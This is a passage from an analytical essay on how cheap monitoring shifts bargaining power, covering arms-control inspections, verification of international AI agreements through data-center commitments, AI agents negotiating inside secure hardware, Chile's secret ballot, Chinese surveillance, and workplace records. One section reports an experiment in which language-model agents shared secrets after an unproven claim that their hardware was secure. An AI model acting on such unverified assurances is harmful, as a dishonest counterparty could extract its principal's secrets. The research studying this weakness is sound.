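Iraq shows how serious this problem can be. By 1996 it had suspended its programs to build nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, although it planned to restart them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the security office that hid the weapons programs and protected him. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. In captured recordings, Saddam and senior officials discuss whether agreeing to an inspection request would endanger the regime.

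American officials mistakenly took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. The officials had reasons for suspicion, since Iraq had concealed most of its biological weapons program for years. An insurer makes a similar mistake if it treats every driver who refuses a tracker as dangerous.

The 1987 treaty that banned land-based intermediate-range missiles shows how better inspection methods can help rivals reach an agreement. The United States first proposed letting inspectors visit any missile site at any time, then realized that it couldn't accept Soviet inspectors in its own factories on those terms. It later proposed inspecting only one Soviet missile factory, using a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving the factory was of the banned type without revealing the design of other missiles. The sensor was one reason for the agreement.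 Another was that Soviet leaders had come to believe that their military opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence.

Governments can sometimes avoid inspections. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit battleships, which took years to build and were hard to hide from spies. They reached no such agreement on aircraft, partly because factories could switch quickly from civilian to military planes. Britain resisted inspections of its forces because inspectors would have seen how few supplies it had.

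These cases show that the trade-off can prevent an agreement, but not how often it is the main obstacle. In a later book, Vaynman also emphasizes domestic politics, arguing that the uncertainty after a change of leader or during social unrest can make agreements possible.

### An inspector that reports only "kept" or "broken"

Coe and Vaynman suggest that a third party could inspect everything and report only whether a government was complying. This would in principle remove the trade-off, but governments may worry that the inspector is biased or that an enemy's spies will get hold of what it has seen.

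An AI inspector could help with the second worry. A human inspector who walks through a missile base remembers the layout, but the two governments could delete an AI system's records after each inspection. They would also have to agree in advance on the questions it will answer, because an inspector that answered yes or no to anything an enemy asked could soon reveal where every missile was.

If the AI reports only that the agreement was broken, and the accused government denies it, nobody else can tell who is right without seeing the evidence, which may contain the secrets the system was supposed to protect. Mistakes would also be dangerous. If the AI checked 500 sites a month with a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent per check, it would wrongly accuse an honest government about once every two months.

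One compromise would be to send human inspectors only to sites where the AI reports a violation. An honest government would then expose a few sites a year instead of all 500. But if the other government could secretly make the AI raise an alarm, it could get inspectors into any base it wanted to see.

### Checking agreements about AI

Governments may also want to limit AI development itself. Harack and colleagues assess which AI agreements governments could verify, assuming that those governments will use AI for military and intelligence work and will want to keep the details secret.

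| Example of an agreement | Could governments verify it today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge about AI risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Yes, with the same condition |
| Pool resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate what data centers compute | No | Yes |
| Regulate weapons that use AI | To a very limited extent | To a limited extent |

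The report's main proposal for data centers works much like the missile sensor. As a data center runs, it produces cryptographic commitments, short strings of characters that fix what code and data it used without revealing them. It later sends the code and data, in encrypted form, to a neutral data center that the governments built and guard together. A program there confirms that the code and data match the strings, tests whether the computation broke the rules, and releases only the result. The inspected government can't substitute innocent data, because the strings wouldn't match.

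Both governments have to trust the equipment that produces the strings. That is a serious problem if the AI chips themselves produce them, because inspectors can't check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Harack and colleagues see more promise in separate devices that record the traffic on a data center's network. These devices could use older, simpler chips that the two sides manufacture together. Harack and colleagues estimate that, with focused work, such devices might be produced and installed in as little as several months, while new features on AI chips would take years.

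*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (June 2026) proposes a way to record everything that enters and leaves a group of AI computers. The recording is only raw evidence, and a further check has to establish whether the computation followed the rules.

Governments would also have to trust the test program in the neutral data center, since it could secretly look for military information instead of violations. Each side could read the other's code, but governments will want to keep some tests secret so that nobody can prepare for them. Harack and colleagues call for research on how to show that a secret test does only what its owner claims. Their list of what is still missing also includes defenses against the most capable hackers, ways to detect tampering with equipment, and a realistic plan for the neutral data center.

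The scheme also covers only the data centers that governments know about. A government can show what happens at a declared site much more easily than it can prove that it has no secret one. Other governments would have to look for signs of secret sites, such as unexplained electricity use or missing chips. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would take a blunter approach to known sites by requiring governments to switch off AI chips whenever inspectors couldn't verify how they were being used.

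Limits on research would be harder to check than limits on computing, because a new method can fit in a short document. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible ways to check limits on research, from whistleblowers and search warrants to reviews of training code. Some aren't ready to use, and Scher warns that others may prove undesirable.

### Selling an idea without giving it away

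An inventor with a cheaper way to make batteries needs an investor. The investor won't pay before seeing the method, but once they have seen it, they could use it without paying. The economist Kenneth Arrow described this problem in 1962. The inventor can ask for a nondisclosure agreement, but to enforce it, they have to find out that the investor used the method and then prove it in court.

*NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an inventor and an investor each send an AI agent into secure hardware, a protected part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner can't read. The inventor's agent reveals the whole method, the investor's agent evaluates it, and the two negotiate a price. If both accept, the system releases the method to the investor and the payment to the inventor. Otherwise it deletes everything, including what the investor's agent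 learned, which a human investor couldn't promise to forget.

Suppose the method is worth $1 million with the investor's help and $400,000 without it. Without a safe way to reveal it, the inventor keeps it secret and earns $400,000. In Stephenson and colleagues' model, the two agents split the extra $600,000 equally, so the investor pays the inventor $700,000 and each is $300,000 better off.

The investor could instead ask for cryptographic proof of particular facts about the invention, without seeing the rest. But the investor may not know what to ask. Stephenson and colleagues imagine a buyer who wants a forklift and receives proof that the product can lift 10,000 pounds using very little gasoline, but the product is an elephant. Revealing even one fact can also help a competitor, who may save years of work just by learning that something is possible.

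The proposal depends on the hardware being secure, and real systems have flaws. Stephenson and colleagues therefore suggest splitting the secret among several hardware providers, so that k of them would have to conspire to steal it. If each has a chance p of being caught and a penalty of C, the arrangement can protect a secret worth up to

k × C × (1 − (1 − p)^k)/(1 − p)^k.

With a penalty of $1 million and a 50 percent chance of catching each provider, a single provider can safely hold a secret worth $1 million. If three would have to conspire, the limit rises to $21 million. But if the chance of catching each one is only 10 percent, three providers can protect only about $1.1 million. These limits hold only if someone will impose the penalty.

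The agents also have to be good enough at valuing inventions. An AI agent might understand a recipe for a battery but be unable to tell whether the battery will last ten years. Stephenson and colleagues show that the arrangement can survive moderate pricing mistakes if the investor sets a maximum price and the inventor's agent rejects low offers. But they assume that mistakes don't grow as inventions become more complex, which seems doubtful.

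An agent also needs to know whether it is inside secure hardware. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, gave ten language models the role of an inventor's agent and scored how much they revealed, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything).

| What the agent learned about its surroundings | Average score |
|---|---|
| They are not secure | 0.30 |
| They are secure, with no proof | 0.45 |
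| They are secure, and a check confirmed it | 0.47 |
| They are supposed to be secure, but the check failed | 0.09 |

A failed check made every model more cautious. After a successful check, Claude Sonnet 4.6 revealed much more, while the older GPT-4o revealed much less. The models also accepted an unproven claim, which is more worrying because a dishonest investor could tell the inventor's agent that it was safe to talk. The inventor could prevent this by having an ordinary program check the hardware before the agent receives any secrets.

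This experiment simulated the checks, and developers have since released stronger models. Even so, the average disclosure score after a successful check was less than half the score for revealing everything, which is what the theory recommends. If the agents hold back that much, the investor may turn down a good idea.

### Proof doesn't punish anyone

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) notes that its methods for tracking chips can't enforce compliance on their own. A government with proof of a violation may still choose not to act. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American institute skeptical of arms control, argues that the US government is usually reluctant to confront violators because it wants to protect the agreement. In Iraq, the United States made the opposite mistake, punishing a violation that inspectors hadn't found.

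Punishment also costs the punisher money. The concrete supplier that starts a price war gives up its own extra $40,000 a month. If its rival's secret discounts cost it only $2,000 a month, it may do better to ignore them, and a rival who knows this can keep cheating on a small scale. A better monitor would reveal every discount, but the supplier would still lose as much in a price war.

Companies with a lawful agreement can deal with small breaches by leaving deposits with a bank, which pays out a fixed sum for each breach. Governments would find this harder, because they would need a deposit large enough to outweigh the military advantage of a breach, and someone both sides trusted to hold it.

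## Evidence on who gains power when monitoring becomes cheap

Some agreements harm people who never signed them. When Danish concrete suppliers could see each other's prices, builders paid more. The buyer and seller of a vote may both be satisfied, but everyone else has to live under the government the vote helps elect.

### Chile's secret ballot

Until 1958, Chile's political parties printed their own ballot papers. A farm worker who wanted to vote Socialist had to ask for the Socialist paper, so his landlord could easily find out how he voted. Landlords had the most influence over inquilinos, permanent workers who lived on their estates. In May 1958 a new law introduced a single official ballot that listed every party, and landlords could no longer check.

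Baland and Robinson (2008) explain in *Land and Power* how landlords could control votes cheaply. Landlords couldn't tell how hard their resident workers, the inquilinos, worked, so they made the job better than the alternatives of migrant labor or the nitrate fields of the northern desert, as in Shapiro and Stiglitz's wage model. Suppose a left-wing worker would want $50 to vote for the right, and his job is worth $400 a year more to him than any other. A party would have to pay him the $50, but his landlord can get the vote for less by threatening to expel him. Parties therefore did better to deal with landlords.

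Baland and Robinson compared the 1957 and 1965 parliamentary elections in 246 municipalities. The right-wing parties' share of the vote fell by 16 percentage points in municipalities with few inquilinos and by 30 points in those with many. In 1957, the right's vote share was about 6 points higher where inquilinos' share of the electorate was 14 points higher. By 1965 this link had disappeared. It had been about equally strong in 1949, 1953 and 1957, so it wasn't fading before the reform.

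The study has no data on how individuals voted, and many new voters registered between the two elections, so Baland and Robinson had to assume which groups the new voters came from. Their main result held under several assumptions. The Christian Democrats, a party founded in 1957, also became popular in the countryside during the 1960s and might have won over some inquilinos even with the old ballots. But that wouldn't easily explain why the link had already weakened by 1961.

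A follow-up study quoted in Bellemare's *Land and Politics* found that the reform lowered land prices by about 26 percent in areas where inquilinos were common. Buyers had apparently been paying for the workers' votes as well as the land.

A secret ballot makes it hard to buy votes, even from people who want to sell them, because the buyer can't check how they voted. But the secrecy has to be compulsory. If voters could choose to show their marked ballots, a landlord could ask to see them and treat a refusal as a vote for the other side, much as an insurer might treat a driver's refusal of a tracker as a sign of risky driving.

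Baland and Robinson point out that employers can use the threat of dismissal to control any political activity they can observe, including protests and union work. An employer could use AI to read workers' messages or recognize their faces at a demonstration, though not to see into a voting booth. Cheap monitoring of the work itself weakens the threat of dismissal. In the earlier wage example, catching shirkers within a week cut the yearly rent from $4,000 to $38, and a worker with only $38 a year to lose has little reason to avoid a protest. The most exposed workers would be those whose jobs are much better than their alternatives for some other reason, such as a rare skill that only one local company needs.

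### Facial recognition and protest

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues studied whether Chinese police buy facial-recognition software to control unrest, and whether the software helps them do so. They matched government purchasing records with 9,267 protests, demands and threats that news outlets reported between 2014 and 2020.

Police bought more of the software in the three months after unrest in their area. A one-standard-deviation increase in unrest raised purchases by about 0.2 standard deviations. To check that unrest was the cause, the researchers looked at unrest they could predict from local weather, which affects whether people gather. This produced a larger estimate of 0.35 to 0.38.

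Testing whether the software reduces protest is harder, because police buy it where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues therefore took weather that usually brings more unrest and tested if it had less effect where police had already bought a lot of the software. An extra standard deviation of past police purchases reduced the weather's effect by a quarter, and by half when police had bought cameras as well. Cameras alone made no clear difference, and neither did AI bought by other public bodies, such as schools and hospitals.

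Unlike the weather, the earlier software purchases weren't random, so places that bought more might also have tightened control in other ways. The basic estimate is also only marginally statistically significant. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

The purchases also helped the companies that won the contracts. Within two years of a police contract that followed unrest, a company had produced about 49 percent more software, including products for private customers, and its chance of starting to export had tripled. *Generalized Disruption* (Beraja and Yuchtman, 2025) reports that autocracies and weak democracies import Chinese surveillance systems in years when they have unrest. One government's spending on surveillance can therefore make it easier for other governments to buy surveillance systems.

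### How much do errors limit a police state?

*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (*Journal of Democracy*, 2026) argues that rulers must choose between missing real threats and punishing harmless people, who may then turn against them. Suppose 1,000 people in a city of 10 million are planning protests. A system that detects 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else would flag 900 planners and about 100,000 other people. A stricter setting might flag only 10,000 of the others but miss half of the planners.

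A ruler who punished everyone on the longer list could still deter protest, because planning a protest would raise a person's chance of punishment from 1 percent to 90 percent. Nearly everyone punished would be innocent. A fair court wouldn't accept that, but a ruler without such courts only has to worry about the anger the punishments cause.

Cheap language models may also make it easier for the police to choose whom on the list to question. At the commercial prices in the first section, transcribing ten hours of phone calls for each of the 100,000 people would cost about $270,000, and having the cheapest model read the transcripts would add $1,500. The police could then question only the people whose calls mentioned a protest.

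People who know that the police are listening choose their words carefully. The more a government represses its people, the less they reveal, and the less useful information it has for training its AI. *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, by Eddie Yang, calls this the "authoritarian data problem". Carnegie Endowment (2026) applies the argument to censorship, where people censor themselves or use coded language. The problem probably limits models trained on a country's own censored internet more than models trained on text from the whole world, but no model can detect a plan that people discuss only in a park with their phones at home.

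Control of the internet hasn't ended protest in China either. *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, from the Peace Research Institute Oslo, notes that people still protest over unpaid wages and land seizures, and that the movement against COVID lockdowns grew in 2022 despite extensive surveillance.

### Monitoring the officials

The Chinese government has also used automatic monitoring against its own officials. Local leaders' careers depend partly on air quality, and until the early 2010s their own staff reported the readings. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compared readings in each city just before and just after its monitors became automatic. Reported levels of the particle pollution PM10 rose by 35 percent and stayed higher. The air is unlikely to have become that much dirtier overnight in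 each city, so the earlier figures had evidently been too low. Residents also began searching online more often for face masks and air filters, which suggests that the false readings had kept people from protecting themselves.

Accurate readings did little to reduce air pollution. *Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets with Technology-Aided Monitoring* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) found that pollution near the automated monitors fell 3.2 percent relative to places farther away. The *Public Policy Bulletin* of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2025) reports that the effect on whole cities was small and statistically insignificant. HKUST's *Effects of Automated Monitoring on Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets* (2025) describes 121 official documents from 72 cities that openly mentioned measures near the monitors, such as traffic restrictions.

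Others interfered with the machines. Officials in Xi'an stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers, and a common trick elsewhere was to spray water near the sensors. In 2016 the central government therefore hired six private companies to run the stations and paid them directly, so that they wouldn't depend on the cities they monitored.

Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, found that the cities got around this by giving the companies other work. The reform raised the chance that a city had given a contract to its assigned company by 16.6 percentage points, from 12.5 percent before the reform. The increase came from cities whose leaders were still young enough for promotion. After such a contract, pollution readings at the city's stations fell, but satellite measurements showed no change. Fisman and colleagues estimate that the deals undid at least 65 percent of the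 reform's improvement in these cities. Cities also took less action against polluting firms near the stations.

The pollution monitors gave the central government more power over local officials, and residents gained because they could also see the readings. Facial recognition gave the police more power over residents. Beraja and Yuchtman conclude that the effect of AI surveillance on people's welfare depends fundamentally on what those who control the state want.

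### Orders that need many people's help

Rulers have always needed soldiers, clerks and police officers to carry out their orders, and have rarely been able to check whether each one obeyed. An officer could let a protester slip away, and a clerk could lose a file or warn a journalist. AI monitoring could weaken this protection against bad orders by making such disobedience easier to detect.

Suppose a president orders 50 officials to falsify an election count, and the plan fails if any of them leaks it. If each has a 5 percent chance of leaking, the plan has an 8 percent chance of staying secret. If AI monitoring of their calls and messages cuts each official's chance of leaking to 0.5 percent, the chance of secrecy rises to 78 percent. Replacing 45 of the officials with software would help the president almost as much, even if nobody monitored the other five. A chief executive who wants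 to hide a dangerous defect faces the same risk of leaks from engineers and could use the same methods.

There is some evidence that AI reduces the number of people a government needs. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) argues that AI greatly reduces the cost and labor of mass surveillance. Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese police departments hired fewer people in the year after they bought facial recognition, and that a larger share of the new hires had desk jobs. But PRIO points out that the Communist Party still relies on a dense network of neighborhood committees, local officials and community police stations. Governments that replace many of these people will also depend more on the cooperation of the few who run the software.

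Rulers could also use monitoring to stop officials from taking bribes or ignoring the law. *AI and Leviathan* (2023), a three-part essay by Samuel Hammond for the Foundation for American Innovation, cites a study of the US government from 1817 to 1905. Railroads and the telegraph made it easier for politicians to monitor distant officials, and the bureaucracy grew. Where monitoring was difficult, politicians relied on small networks of people they trusted personally. Easier monitoring therefore helped build a modern state, which can collect taxes fairly or oppress people more efficiently.

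### When private companies enforce the rules

Hammond expects AI to weaken democratic governments relative to private organizations. Governments have to respect constitutional rights, such as the American right not to testify against oneself, but a private company can make monitoring a condition of entry, as airports do with face scanners and searches. Hammond also expects private organizations to adopt AI faster. If they can keep order and settle disputes more cheaply than governments, people will turn to them, and public services will lose users and support.

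In the third FAI essay, Hammond writes that taxis' share of trips in New York fell from about 90 percent to about 10 percent in five years as passengers switched to ride-hailing apps. A public commission had set the rules for taxis, while the apps relied on tracking and ratings. Hammond expects a similar shift toward private arbitration by AI, insurers that certify food and workplaces, and neighborhoods that pool their doorbell cameras. Each customer may be better off, as Uber passengers were when drivers took fewer detours. But people who can't afford a private service are left with a public one that fewer voters care about.

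The taxi example doesn't show how much monitoring mattered, because the apps also made it easier to get a ride. Governments can also regulate private monitoring, as California and the European Union have begun to do in workplaces. Hammond presents the forecast as informed speculation about what happens if the American government hardly changes.

Strong enforcement by the government has dangers too. Legislators often set penalties expecting that most rule-breakers will not be caught. Suppose a commuter drives slightly over the limit five times a day, 250 days a year, and the fine is $150. If police catch one violation in a thousand, the driver pays about $190 a year on average. If cameras catch every violation, the driver owes $187,500 a year. Most drivers would slow down, which is an improvement if the limit is right. But, as with truckers' hours, the limit may be too strict to enforce in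 full.

A legislature could solve the problem with fines by lowering them as detection improves. A law that is wrong altogether is harder to correct. Same-sex couples lived together for decades in places where the law forbade it, and people who knew them came to see that the law was unjust. If the police had caught every couple, fewer people would have been left to change anyone's mind.

### Bargains between neighbors

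Supporters of a more hopeful view argue that cheap bargaining and enforcement could let ordinary people settle problems that now require a government or a court. They call this "Coasean bargaining at scale", after Ronald Coase's argument that people could settle many conflicts themselves if making deals cost nothing. Hammond notes that people could in principle trade rights over clean air, but taxing polluters is easier because trading would require so many people to negotiate.

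Suppose a bar earns $400 a night by playing loud music after midnight, and each of its 200 neighbors would pay $3 a night for silence. Together they would pay $600, more than the bar earns from the music. But if joining the negotiation takes each neighbor $20 of time, they won't bother. If AI agents could negotiate for 10 cents per neighbor, each neighbor could pay the bar $2.50 a night to stop. The bar would gain $100 and each neighbor 40 cents. A microphone and an AI monitor could confirm that the bar stayed quiet, without anyone having to call the police.

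Each neighbor would do better by pretending not to mind the noise and letting the others pay the bar to be quiet. The microphone can measure the music but not how much anyone dislikes it. A bar that expects payment for silence also has a reason to play louder. A neighbor who badly needs sleep but has no money can't offer the bar anything.

Who gains also depends on who has the right at the start. If the law entitled the neighbors to silence, the bar would have to pay them to allow the music, and the $400 wouldn't be enough to buy out all 200. The music stops either way, but the neighbors pay $500 a night only if the bar has the right to play. AI agents could help people use the rights they have, but legislators and courts would still decide who has them.

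### Why it matters whether workers can leave

Hammond says that people who dislike a private organization's rules can always move, quit or leave. How much this protects them depends on where else they can go. In *The Economics of Labor Coercion* (2011), Daron Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky model an employer who can spend money to make refusing a job worse for a worker, for example by hiring armed guards. In the model, coerced workers work harder, but they lose more than the employer gains.

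Suppose a worker's best alternative is worth $30,000 a year, and an employer can spend $3,000 on threats that make it worth only $22,000. The employer can then offer the worker $8,000 less and gain $5,000 after paying for the threats, but the two together are $3,000 worse off.

In the model, employers use less coercion when workers have better alternatives, because they get less work out of those workers and so gain less from coercing them. Employers use more coercion when the price of what workers produce rises, because the workers' effort is then worth more. A labor shortage can both improve workers' alternatives and raise the price of their output, so it can reduce or increase coercion, depending on which effect is larger.

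Acemoglu and Wolitzky write about force, but a shared record could give employers some of the same power over workers for less money. If every delivery app could see a courier's scores from the others, one company could threaten to spoil the courier's chances everywhere with a low score. If threatening workers this way cost $100 instead of $3,000, many more employers could afford it. A courier who could take a good record to a new app but leave a disputed one behind would be harder to threaten.

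### Who holds the record?

Suppose a warehouse pays $20 an hour but makes workers wait 15 minutes a day in a security line before they clock in, and the law requires it to pay for that time. Each worker loses $1,250 over 250 days. The entrance badges record when people arrive, and an AI system can compare those times with the payroll at almost no cost. The table shows what a claim might be worth to a worker, given assumed costs and chances of winning.

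| Who holds the badge record | Chance of winning | Cost of claiming | Average gain from claiming |
|---|---|---|---|
| The employer alone | 20% | $500 | –$250 |
| The employer, with a copy for each worker | 80% | $100 | $900 |
| A neutral party | 90% | $100 | $1,025 |

If only the employer has the record of when workers arrived, the workers have to rely on memory or pay someone to demand the data, so making a claim isn't worth it. If they have their own copies, they can prove when they arrived. Having a neutral party run the system helps them a little more, because an employer who runs it could alter the times before anyone receives a copy.

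Copies alone may not make the employer pay on time. If the warehouse has 200 workers, the employer saves $250,000 a year by not paying for time in the line. If half of the workers claim and 80 percent of those win, the employer pays back only $100,000. Even if the law doubles the back pay, the employer is $50,000 ahead. If software prepared a claim for every worker, the employer would owe an average of $400,000 in doubled back pay, and paying for the time would be cheaper.

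The same record could also hurt the workers. It may show that someone left ten minutes early on Fridays, and the employer could use such lapses to punish whoever complains first. Workers with few other job options might then stay quiet even with perfect proof of unpaid time. A neutral party could reduce this danger by reporting only how much unpaid time each worker spent on site, just as the proposed arms inspector would report only whether a government complied.

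But the neutral party may have a reason to favor the employer. A company that stores badge records for the warehouse may also want to sell the warehouse payroll software, just as the Chinese monitoring companies wanted contracts from the cities. The workers could insist that the company take no other business from their employer. They could also compare its figures with location records from a few of their own phones, much as researchers used satellites to check the pollution stations.
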